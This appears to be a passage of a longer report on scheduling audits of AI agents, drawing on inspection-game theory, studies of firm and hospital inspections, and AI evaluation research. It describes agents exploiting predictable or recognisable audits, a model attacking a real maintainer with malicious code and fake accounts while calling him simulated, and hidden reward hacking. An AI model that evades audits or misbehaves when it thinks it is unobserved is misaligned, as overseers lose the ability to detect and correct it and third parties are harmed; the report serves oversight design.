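Missed violations matter much more than occasional false alarms here. A less reliable audit should also come earlier, because a missed violation continues until the end of the period.

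### What the agent stands to gain or lose

For an AI agent in training, the reward serves as *b* and *f*. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a *solver* that answers questions and an *auditor* that decides whether to check the answers. The paper calls the solver "incentivized" to do something only if the training signal makes that behavior more likely, whether or not the solver reasons about rewards.

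Their game has the same structure as the basic one. The solver gets some extra benefit from a misaligned answer, for example because a persuasive wrong answer pleases human raters, and loses reward if an audit exposes it. The equilibrium audit rate is the extra benefit divided by the lost reward. If the benefit is 1 and the lost reward is 5, the rate is again 20%. Agarwal and colleagues also penalize the auditor for each good answer it audits, which raises the violation rate. They find the same paradox, in which a well-behaved solver weakens the auditor's incentive to audit.

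Two learners that adjust gradually may not settle at the model's equilibrium, so a controller changes the rewards during training, choosing among eight sets of rewards based on the results so far. In the main experiment, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs or declined to answer, and another copy wrote tests to expose bugs. The share of problems with a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed at about 60% when training used fixed rewards or no auditor.

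On a separate set of 400 problems, the model's wrong-answer rate was 56.75%, compared with 84% for one of the fixed-reward methods. However, the model solved fewer problems than that method because it declined to answer so often. Each method had only one training run. The experiment shows that changing rewards can make a model more cautious, but it doesn't test whether occasional audits deter the model, because the auditor saw every program.

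Agarwal and colleagues also propose using a judge to check the auditor. The judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random share of the rest, chosen after the auditor has decided. If the judge finds a violation the auditor missed, both the auditor and the solver can lose reward. This penalty gives the auditor a reason to keep checking even when violations are rare, but it must be large enough to outweigh what the solver gains.

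After training, an audit no longer changes the reward. Many agents start each session without memory of earlier ones, and a review next week can't affect a session that has already ended. The agent may still behave as if audits matter because it learned to do so in training, but the company can't strengthen that habit by auditing more often. A check during the session can penalize the agent, for example by ending the task. If the check only blocks the action and lets the agent carry on, *f* is zero and the deterring rate is 100%, because the agent loses nothing by trying.

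Retraining and shutdown correct a fault regardless of what the agent wants, but they deter only an agent that cares what happens to the model after the session. If such an agent planned across all its sessions, even a modest audit rate could be a strong deterrent. With audits of 20% of sessions, an agent that committed ten violations in separate sessions would have an 11% chance of escaping detection. But an agent that wanted to avoid retraining would also have a reason to hide its violations. If hiding them halved the chance that an audit detected them, 40% of sessions would have to be audited to deter the agent as strongly.

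A company can test whether expecting audits changes its agent's behavior by telling different copies of the agent that it audits 1%, 20% or 50% of sessions, giving them the same tempting tasks, and comparing how often they violate the rules. If the copies violate the rules equally often, the audits aren't deterring violations and only help the company find and correct faults, so it should set the audit frequency by how much harm undetected faults would do. The message might also improve behavior by reminding the agent of the rules, so some copies should get a reminder that doesn't mention audits.

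Inspection games fit the relationship between a regulator and an AI developer more directly. A developer remembers past audits, plans for future ones and can lose money through fines, so a regulator can estimate *b* and *f* in dollars. If skipping a required test saves a developer $1 million and the fine leaves it $9 million worse off, a regulator that can commit to an audit rate has to check slightly more than one test in ten to deter skipping.

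## Random or scheduled audits

Random audits can deter an agent that keeps track of when audits happen, but on average they take longer than scheduled audits to find faults that start by chance. The size of the extra delay depends on how the auditor draws the dates.

### The cost of random dates

The table compares four schedules that each average one audit every 10 days. The delays follow from the formula for uneven gaps, assuming that audits catch every fault and give results immediately.

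| Schedule | Average delay | Chance of a delay over 10 days | Longest possible delay | Lowest total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic: every 10 days | 5 days | 0% | 10 days | $100 |
| Block: one audit at a random time in each 10-day block | 5.8 days | 17% | 20 days | $108 |
| Uniform: each gap drawn at random from 0 to 20 days | 6.7 days | 25% | 20 days | $115 |
| Memoryless: the same chance at every moment | 10 days | 37% | No limit | $141 |

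The last column uses the running example's costs and gives each schedule its own best average interval. The memoryless schedule's best interval is about 7 days instead of 10. Even at that interval, it costs 41% more than periodic audits.

The memoryless schedule does worst because its gaps vary the most. At any moment, the average time is 10 days since the last audit and 10 days until the next, so the gap in which a fault starts averages 20 days.

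Random timing adds less to the cost when audits often miss faults. If each audit has an independent 50% chance of finding a fault, the average delay is 15 days with periodic audits and 20 days with memoryless ones. At their best rates, periodic audits cost $173 a day and memoryless ones cost $200, only 15% more, because most of the delay comes from missed faults rather than the timing of audits.

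Even when they are not anticipated, audits on fixed dates can miss faults that depend on the day of the week. A company that tests its agent every second Monday will always miss a fault that appears only under weekend traffic. Auditing every 10 days avoids this because the audits eventually fall on every day of the week.

### What an agent can learn from the last audit

Suppose an agent notices every audit and can break a rule for one day without leaving a trace. Under a periodic schedule, it soon learns that nine days out of ten are safe. Under a block schedule, after each audit it is safe until the block ends, and these safe periods cover half of all days on average.

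If the gaps between audits are drawn from a uniform distribution, an audit can happen on any day, but the chance is only 5% on the first day after an audit. It rises to 10% after 10 days without one and to 20% after 15, so the agent would do best to misbehave soon after an audit. Under a memoryless schedule, the chance is about 10% every day, and knowing the date of the last audit doesn't help the agent.

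Random dates help less against a violation that continues until an audit finds it. If the agent starts right after an audit, the violation lasts 10 days on average under the periodic, uniform and memoryless schedules. The only benefit of the memoryless schedule here is that the agent gains nothing by starting at that moment. The block schedule is worse, because the agent can wait for an audit that falls at the start of a block, when the next one is 15 days away on average.

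Hiding the audits makes the block schedule much stronger. An agent that can't tell when audits happen faces a 10% chance of an audit each day, the same as under a memoryless schedule. A continuing violation lasts at most 6.3 days on average, whenever it starts. A company that can hide its audits therefore gets better protection for $108 a day than a memoryless schedule gives for $141.

### Why the economic models disagree

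Varas and colleagues recommend periodic inspections for gathering information and random ones for motivating the firm being inspected. In their model, a firm works to improve its quality, but chance may undo the improvement before the next inspection. An inspection *t* days away therefore gives the firm $e^{-at}$ times the incentive of an immediate one, where the rate *a* combines how quickly quality changes with how impatient the firm is. The firm makes an effort as long as the average of $e^{-at}$ over the possible dates of the next inspection is at least *w*, a threshold that rises with the cost of effort.

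With fixed dates, the incentive is weakest just after an inspection, so the longest interval that works is

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/w)}{a}$$

With a constant random rate of *m* inspections a day, the average is *m*/(*m* + *a*) at every moment, so the lowest rate that works is

$$m = \frac{aw}{1-w}$$

If *a* is 5% a day and *w* is one half, fixed inspections must happen every 13.9 days, but random ones only every 20 days on average. Just before a fixed inspection, the incentive is twice as strong as necessary. A random schedule always keeps it at the necessary level, so it needs about 30% fewer inspections.

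The information from an inspection is more valuable the longer ago the last one was, but its value grows quickly at first and then levels off because the regulator's uncertainty can only grow so far. A regulator that wants both information and effort from firms should therefore start with a quiet period, inspect with some probability on its last day, and then switch to a constant random rate. In the example, a regulator that left firms alone for a week would inspect 42% of them on day 7 and the rest at random after that, with a chance of about 5% a day. The average gap between inspections is 18.6 days, so the quiet week requires only 7% more inspections than the purely random schedule.

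Varas and colleagues also prove that fixed dates are best when the regulator values information and inspections are cheap enough. The regulator then inspects often enough to gather information that the same inspections give the firm sufficient incentive. By the same reasoning, a company could run cheap automated tests on fixed dates and expensive reviews on random ones.

A very small budget can favour predictability too. Varas and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Lazear, who concluded that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. In the basic inspection game, for example, the auditor had to check 20% of periods to deter the agent. If it can check only 10% and spreads its audits evenly, the agent violates in every period. If it instead announces that it will check 20% of the periods in which the agent handles payments, and these are half of all periods,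 it deters violations in that half.

*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) models an inspector who can't be held to a schedule. A firm reports its own violations, and the inspector checks whether the reports are true. In equilibrium they always are, so the inspector knows each result in advance and is tempted to skip inspections to save their cost. The inspector keeps inspecting only because the firm would stop complying if it saw that inspections had lapsed.

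An inspector that can't commit to following a schedule gains nothing from randomizing its inspection dates. The firm notices a missed inspection immediately if the dates are fixed, but if they are random, it can't tell a skipped inspection from a long gap that arose by chance. The inspector will therefore follow a random schedule only if every possible date is equally good for it, and in that case it could fix one of those dates in advance and do just as well.

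If the inspector can commit to a policy in advance, random inspections cost strictly less than fixed ones in the same model. The advantage is largest where compliance changes quickly, because a firm could break the rules and be back in compliance by the next fixed date. As compliance changes faster, fixed inspections have to come closer together, and their cost grows without limit.

Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways for an inspector to commit to inspecting. One is to have one body decide when to inspect and another bear the cost. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. The other is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the results, so that anyone can count them. A company with only one agent could publish a hash of its audit dates at the start of each quarter, adding random text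 so that nobody can guess the dates, and reveal them at the end. Outsiders could then compare the dates with the audit reports.

Achim and Knoepfle also cite a 2023 paper by Ball and Knoepfle, in which the inspector can commit to an inspection policy in advance, but the best timing depends on the agent's job. The agent works on a project that ends in either a breakthrough or a breakdown. Work makes breakthroughs happen sooner and prevents breakdowns. An inspection reveals whether the agent has shirked, and if it has, the inspector ends the project.

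Fixed inspection dates suit jobs that aim for a breakthrough, such as research. Shirking makes the project last longer, so a shirking agent expects to face even a distant inspection, while a working agent will often have finished by then and won't need to be inspected. Random inspections at a constant rate suit jobs that aim to prevent a breakdown, such as guarding a nuclear plant. A shirking agent may cause a breakdown before a distant inspection takes place, so only inspections in the near future deter it, and a constant random rate means that one could always be near.

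That model's formulas give the minimum average number of inspections needed to prevent shirking under each schedule. Suppose that shirking for the whole project is worth twice as much to the agent as working. If work halves the project's length, the inspector needs an average of 0.33 inspections per project with fixed dates and 0.5 with random ones. If work doubles the length, the inspector needs 2.4 with fixed dates and 2 with random ones. If work doesn't affect the length, both schedules require the same average number.

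That last result conflicts with the one from Varas and colleagues because inspections reveal different things in the two models. In the Varas model, inspections show only current quality, so a firm can neglect its work early on and still recover in time. In Ball and Knoepfle's main model, evidence of shirking never disappears.

A reviewer who reads an AI agent's complete logs, which the agent can't alter, can discover on day 10 what the agent did on day 2, but a set of test questions given on day 10 shows only how the agent behaves that day. Random dates therefore matter more for such tests than for reviews of complete logs.

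Ball and Knoepfle also consider inspections that can miss shirking. A second inspection soon after the first would probably give the same result, which is a reason to space them out. When preventing breakdowns matters enough, their best schedule again has a quiet period, a chance of an inspection on the last day of that period, and random inspections at a constant rate after that.

In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong, 2022), an employer chooses both the timing and the precision of each check. The best scheme is again random, but the checks that can lead to dismissal become rarer and more precise the longer the worker stays, because a long-serving worker has more to lose. This reason for checking less often would not apply to an AI agent with no stake in staying deployed.

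### Evidence from inspections of firms and hospitals

Air pollution monitoring in the United States shows what can happen when everyone knows the dates. Many sites measured particle pollution only every sixth day, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published before each year began. The EPA used a fixed cycle because random dates would have cost more to administer.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to measure pollution on the other five days. Around the 1,193 sites in the main analysis, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit. When pollution was far below the limit, there was no detectable gap.

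Several checks support the conclusion that people were responding to the monitoring schedule. Sites that measured every day showed no gap on the same dates. When a monitor that ran once every six days closed, the gap around it disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days it would have measured. Local governments also seem to have contributed, since they were about 10% more likely to issue public pollution warnings on monitored days.

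Sites that measured every third day had no significant gap either, although Zou did find a response at those far from any daily monitor. Measuring more often may reduce gaming even when the schedule is public. But in the EPA's 1993 figures, a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily measurements, compared with about $21,000 with measurements every sixth day.

The effect was much larger in a study of kitchens in Maricopa County, Arizona. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, the county began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video at prearranged times. It continued surprise visits to most other food businesses. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 619 businesses that switched to video with 13,660 that did not.

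An inspector may also see less by video, so Makofske first looked at five violations that inspectors test for in both kinds of inspection, such as food at the wrong temperature. Inspectors found 53% fewer of these by video than before, and the drop disappeared at the next surprise visit. The drop was already there at the first video inspection, so the businesses didn't need experience to take advantage of the warning.

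The video inspections found 39% fewer violations of all kinds. The first surprise visit afterwards found 25% more than before the switch. This suggests that the kitchens had not only tidied up for the camera but also become less careful between inspections. The pandemic may also have changed these kitchens in ways that it did not change the comparison group.

Staff can also learn of a surprise inspection while inspectors are still elsewhere in the building. In Las Vegas, inspectors often check several restaurants in the same casino or hotel on one trip. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (Makofske, 2020) used this practice to study the effect of a short warning. According to Makofske's 2024 summary, inspectors found significantly more violations at the same restaurant when they visited it first, and the difference came from problems that staff can fix quickly. In similar buildings in Los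 Angeles County, inspectors found more violations on days when they checked only one business (Makofske, 2018, *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*). A company that audits several agents in turn could have the same problem if the agents share files or the same team runs them all. It can avoid this by auditing them at the same time.

A randomised trial in Denmark found no benefit from surprise inspections. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. All 23 expected inspectors on a known date, but inspectors arrived at the unannounced group about three months early. In 16,202 measurements, full compliance was 0.6 percentage points lower with unannounced inspections, a difference that chance could easily explain. The true difference could plausibly be between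 2.5 points lower and 1.3 points higher. The researchers had planned for a difference of about 5 points.

The hospitals had little reason to prepare, because the results would stay private and could not affect their accreditation. They also had little to hide, since they were fully compliant in about 96% of measurements. The trial therefore shows that announced inspections can be as informative as unannounced ones when the results have no consequences, but not whether this holds when a hospital could lose its accreditation.

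US hospitals do have something to lose, and even a surprise inspection seems to change what the inspectors see. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The study covered 1.7 million patients at 1,984 hospitals. According to Healthcare Dive, 7.03% of patients admitted in inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in other weeks.

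The difference was largest in major teaching hospitals, where mortality was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. After adjustment, the gap was 0.38 percentage points, but the data were also consistent with a gap as small as 0.03 points. The number of admissions, the length of stay and the study's secondary outcomes didn't change significantly, so it is unclear what the staff did differently. The study didn't compare surprise inspections with announced ones, so it can't show which work better.

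Varas and colleagues cite a finding that injury rates fell 9.4% at US firms that received random safety inspections, relative to firms that received none. More frequent inspections don't always help. Makofske describes an experiment by Duflo and colleagues that doubled the frequency of environmental inspections at Indian factories. Inspectors cited the factories for more violations, but average emissions didn't change.

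An announced audit can deter cheating when the evidence lasts. In an experiment published in 2007, the economist Benjamin Olken raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% for some of more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The villages knew in advance. Missing spending, the gap between the reported cost and an independent estimate by engineers, fell by about 8 percentage points. A road built with too little material still has too little when the auditor arrives, so advance notice doesn't help a dishonest builder hide it. Notice does help when the evidence can be removed, as when a kitchen manager throws out spoiled food before an inspection.

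### How far AI agents resemble firms

This evidence applies most directly to AI developers because they are firms too, so a regulator should expect them to prepare for announced tests as the kitchens did. It also applies to the people who run an agent, who could restart it, clear its workspace or give it easier tasks before an audit they know about.

The agents themselves may respond to audits less than people do, or more. An agent that starts every session without memory can't tell how long it has been since the last audit unless it can read a calendar, an old report or another agent's notes. If it also has nothing to lose from a bad result, announced and surprise audits may give similar findings, as they did in Denmark. But an agent can change its behaviour from one request to the next, faster than staff can clean a kitchen, so if it does respond to audits, even a very short warning could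 be enough.

The experiment with different stated audit rates, described in the discussion of inspection games, could also test timing. The company would tell some copies of an agent that it reviews their work every Monday, and tell others that it reviews their work on one random day each week. It would then give all of them the same tempting tasks, with dates spread over the week. If the Monday group misbehaves more on other days, the agent is responding to the schedule. If that group behaves the same all week, random dates probably add no deterrence, and the company can use the cheaper periodic schedule.

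A company can also look for gaming in its ordinary audit results. Suppose that half of the audits in the running example are on announced dates and half are on random ones, and that each audit covers 150 sessions. After a year, the company would have about 2,700 sessions of each kind. If the sessions are independent, it could distinguish a misbehaviour rate of 2% on announced dates from one of 3.5% on random dates about nine times out of ten.

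### Combining a maximum gap with random audits

A purely memoryless schedule sometimes leaves an agent unaudited for a long time. With an average of one audit every 10 days, 5% of faults that arise at random would go undetected for more than 30 days. Setting a maximum gap between audits prevents this.

A simple design combines a fixed audit every 20 days with random ones that also average one every 20 days, so the total is still one audit every 10 days. Chance faults go undetected for 7.4 days on average, and no fault lasts more than 20 days. An agent that sees every audit still faces a 5% chance of a surprise audit each day. However, a fixed audit sometimes comes just after a random one and finds nothing new.

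The company can avoid this waste by restarting the clock after every audit. It audits at random, with a chance of about 8% a day, and holds an audit on day 20 if none has happened by then. About one in five gaps between audits lasts the full 20 days. The average delay is 7.5 days, almost the same as before, but the daily chance of a surprise audit is 8% instead of 5%. Each of the two designs costs about $122 a day at its own best rate in the running example, roughly halfway between the periodic and memoryless schedules.

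The simple design is still better for a company that wants to detect gaming, because it schedules half of the audits on fixed dates. In the design that restarts the clock, only about a fifth fall on the predictable day, so comparing announced and surprise results would take longer.

The quiet period in the economic models works for firms because neglect on the first day can still show up a week later. It is riskier for AI agents, because an agent that can misbehave for a day without leaving a trace could do so all week without being caught. A quiet period is therefore suitable for reviews of complete logs but not for tests of current behaviour.

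A company with many agents can make the audit dates random for each agent while keeping its workload steady. If it has 20 agents and audits two each day, chosen at random, each agent has a 10% chance of being audited on any given day. Because the daily number is fixed, anyone who sees the records can tell if the team skips an audit. About one in eight gaps between audits would last more than 20 days, so any agent that has gone 20 days without an audit should be audited next. The order of the day's audits should also be random, because food inspectors tend to report fewer violations as the day goes on, and human reviewers of agents may do the same.

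Past incidents can also affect when to audit. *Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts* analyses a worker whose effort makes accidents less frequent, and an employer who can guarantee effort by watching. The best times to watch depend on when earlier accidents happened. A company could similarly raise the daily chance of auditing an agent for a few weeks after an incident.

For a single agent whose audits can stay hidden, one audit at a random time in each block is a good default. In the running example, this costs $8 a day (about $2,900 a year) more than a periodic schedule. At $2,000 of damage a day, random dates are worth the extra cost if they prevent at least a day and a half of deliberate misbehaviour each year.

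## When an agent can recognise or predict an audit

Random timing hides the date of an audit, but an agent may still recognise the audit from its contents. Suppose a company tests its agent on unannounced days, but every test uses invented customers, an empty mailbox and the same opening instructions. The agent can follow the rules whenever the mailbox is empty and break them the rest of the time.

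This problem affects tests, in which the company gives the agent a made-up task. It doesn't affect reviews of real work if the company picks the sessions after they end, because nothing in a session shows the agent whether anyone will review it.

### How many tests it takes to deter

Suppose tests make up a share *p* of an agent's sessions. The agent recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and never mistakes real work for a test. When it sees no sign of a test, the chance that the session is a test anyway is

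$$\frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

The top line is the share of sessions that are unrecognised tests, and the bottom line is the share of sessions that show no sign of a test. To deter the agent, this chance must reach the threshold from the basic inspection game, *p*\* = 20%. Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{p^*}{1 - r(1-p^*)}$$

| Tests the agent recognises, *r* | Share of sessions that must be tests | Tests per 1,000 real sessions |
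|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 250 |
| 50% | 33% | 500 |
| 75% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 71% | 2,500 |
| 99% | 96% | 25,000 |
| 100% | No share is enough | No number is enough |

The company always needs 250 unrecognised tests for every 1,000 real sessions. If the agent recognises nine tests out of ten, the company has to run 2,500 to get 250 that it doesn't recognise. If the agent recognises every test, it can break the rules in real work without risking being caught by a test.

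Recognition also makes the tests less informative. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of sessions but never in a test it recognises. With *r* = 90%, it misbehaves in only 0.2% of tests, so the chance that 150 test sessions reveal the fault falls from 95% to 26%. The 26% figure holds only if the agent recognises each session independently. If all 150 share a template, it may recognise all of them, and running more sessions from that template would not help.

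An agent that sometimes mistakes real work for a test is easier to deter. If the company put the usual signs of a test on half of its real sessions, the required share at *r* = 90% would fall from 71% to 56%. This works only if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, but a recent incident suggests that some models may behave worse.

### An agent that took real people for part of a test

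In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

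In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The model wrote that the maintainer was a simulated part of the exercise. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run in a simulation without internet access. They added up to 16 facts to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these facts added, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

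Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were often poor. For example, it cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers have one. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured it, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the training process.

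### Saying it, detecting it and acting on it

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model can recognise a test without saying so, and even when it mentions the test, it may not change what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues measured some of these differences in 100 other simulated hacking challenges.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the task was for, it named an alignment test in 45%. Counting unprompted remarks could therefore greatly understate awareness, but asking about a task's purpose may give the model an idea it did not have while working.

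Neither figure is the *r* in the formula, because both cover only tests. A model that called every session a test would score 100% without being able to tell tests from real sessions. Measuring *r* requires real sessions as well. The choice of measure matters because an *r* of 2% would barely change the required share of tests, while an *r* of 45% would raise it from 20% to 31%.

The same challenges show how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test and how often it said its tool results were fabricated.

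| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its surroundings were fake, yet it attempted the attack in about a third of runs. It might have acted differently on the real internet, but its instructions prohibited the attack either way. The newest Anthropic models rarely or never attempted the attack, and they suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. A model may be less careful if it thinks nobody real can get hurt, and more careful if it thinks someone is judging its conduct. A comparison of eight models can't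 establish either effect, since the models also differ in ability and training.

Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer Anthropic models behaved better because they were better aligned or because they recognised the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this. To settle the question, researchers would need to change the signs that a task is a test, keep the task itself the same, and see whether the models' behaviour changes.

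A company can estimate how much recognition weakens its tests by comparing the agent's behaviour in tests and in real work. If the agent breaks a rule in 2% of real sessions but only 0.2% of tests with similar tasks, the tests catch as few violations as they would if the agent recognised 90% of them and always followed the rule in those. The tasks must be closely matched, because easier tests could produce the same gap.

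Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal traffic. At that rate, a company with 1,000 real sessions a day would have seven or eight in which the agent reasons as if its actions had no consequences.

Earlier models seem to have been easier to fool. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated the work of a coding assistant inside an AI company and tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, both from 2025. None could reliably distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones. GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the July incident. The two simulations were different, so this is only weak evidence of a trend.

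Measurements based on written reasoning may also become less reliable. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". According to the same commentary, GPT-6 Astra can do more without writing any reasoning and has more control over what it writes. A model that mentions tests less often could therefore still be recognising them just as often.

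### Auditors that can't pick at random

An agent may not need to recognise an audit if it can predict the auditor's choices. This is a risk when a company asks a language model to choose which sessions to audit. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested whether six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, could choose at random.

In one task, Foster told each model to pick one letter with a given probability and another letter otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal and the models could reason first, Haiku and Gemini always picked the likelier letter, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 decisions. An auditor that worked this way would audit almost no sessions if told to audit 10% of them.

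When the models could see their earlier choices and the probabilities were equal, five of the six came close to an even split by switching letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. If an auditor alternated like this, an agent that noticed one audit could break the rules in the next session with only a 1% to 20% chance of being audited, even though the auditor checks half of all sessions.

Some models filled quotas instead of choosing at random. When told to pick a named letter with a probability of one third, the open model Gemma 4 picked it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten choices. Random choice would do that in about 12. If a model scheduled audits this way, an agent that had seen three audits in a set of ten could expect no more until the next set.

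Letting the models request a random number from a generator largely solved the problem. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. Even perfectly random choices would have shown an error of about 1.3–2.5 points in samples of these sizes.

The generator helped less when the models also had to decide on the probabilities. In one game, one player tried to match the other's choice while the other tried to avoid a match. Against four of the six models, an opponent who had studied their past choices could still earn about 4% to 14% more than against ideal play. Some models often did not use the generator. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions when the prizes were unequal.

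The models also gave too much weight to their own prizes, as people do in the same game. A model left to set an audit rate might therefore base it on the cost of audits instead of on what the agent can gain and lose.

People should therefore set the audit rate, and ordinary software should select the sessions at random. The language model can then review them. This division matters most when the auditor and the agent run on the same model, because the agent might otherwise predict the auditor's choices from its own.

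### Organisations that know the dates

Random dates are also predictable if the auditor publishes them in advance. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates an organisation that reports on itself to a regulator 12 times. The organisation overstated its results by five percentage points, but only in reports it knew the regulator would not check. None of the five audit policies, including one with randomly chosen dates, caught this. One policy called for more audits after a suspicious result, but the organisation never produced a suspicious result.

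When the regulator kept the random dates private, it caught the organisation in every simulation, usually within the first few reports. This was true whether the organisation overstated every result or tried to guess the dates.

An organisation can also get a false figure past an audit by reporting on a small sample. With 1,000 cases, the simulated regulator's margin of error was about 3 points, so it caught a five-point overstatement. When the organisation reported on only 100 cases, the margin grew to nearly 10 points and the same overstatement passed. Checking every report would not have helped, but requiring a minimum sample size exposed the problem at the first audit. That requirement would also penalise an honest organisation with few cases.

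Burnat and Davidson did not use data on real firms, so their results can't show how common these tactics are. The same weaknesses could arise when an AI agent chooses which of its results to show a reviewer, so the company should take the sample from the full logs itself.

### When audit results become a training signal

Companies want to train away the faults that an audit finds. But when training penalises detected misbehaviour, a model can improve its score either by misbehaving less or by making its misbehaviour harder to detect. Training strengthens whichever change raises the score.

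Suppose a company has 100 versions of an agent, of which 50 have no fault, 40 have a fault that the audit can detect and 10 have one that it can't. If the company discards the versions that fail, 60 remain and 10 of them are faulty. If it instead trains the 40 until they pass, and half of them learn only to hide the fault, all 100 pass, but 30 have faults that repeating the same audit would not reveal.

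The Google training run described earlier, in which the share of unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, shows how this can happen. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to figures quoted by Cheng, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common.

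If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, while unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have reported a modest improvement. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere.

OpenAI has had similar accidents. Its policy is not to grade written reasoning during training, but a new automated check found that it had done so in some runs. Those runs affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. The company found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Developers should still check for accidental grading, because it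 can weaken the audits that would otherwise reveal the damage.

Audit results can still guide training without being used as the reward. If an audit shows that agents copy answers from a leftover folder, engineers can delete the folder. This removes the opportunity to cheat without giving the model a reason to conceal anything.

### Reviewing, replaying and holding back

Reviewing real sessions is the best protection against recognition. It makes *r* zero, so a company that needs a 20% audit rate can review 20% of sessions. The combined schedules with a maximum gap also work well here, provided the agent can't tell which sessions the company has selected.

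The main weakness of reviews is that they can miss rare opportunities to do harm. If an agent gets a chance to steal a password in one session out of 10,000, a random sample of 150 sessions has only a 1.5% chance of including that session. Reviewers can also accept a model's bad reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's conclusion that its monitor would probably have missed one incident involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

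Large searches of old records can find rare cases, but only if they cover the records that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that Anthropic did not come across until August.

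Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. Searching the first 141,000 transcripts more often would not have found the January case sooner.

Replaying real tasks is useful for testing rare but dangerous decisions. The company gives a copy of the agent the record of a real session up to the decision, then lets it continue with simulated tools. It can repeat that moment hundreds of times without risk to anyone. But the simulated tools have to give believable results, and the wording of the record matters. In the July incident, the automatic summaries called real people "personas", so Järviniemi and colleagues replaced such terms before their replays.

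A company can check how convincing its replays are by mixing them with an equal number of real sessions and asking the agent which are which. The agent's overall accuracy can be close to guessing even if it reliably recognises some replays. An agent that recognised one replay in five with certainty and called everything else real would be right 60% of the time, but its *r* would be 20%, and the company would need tests to make up 24% of sessions instead of 20%. The company should repeat this check for every new model.

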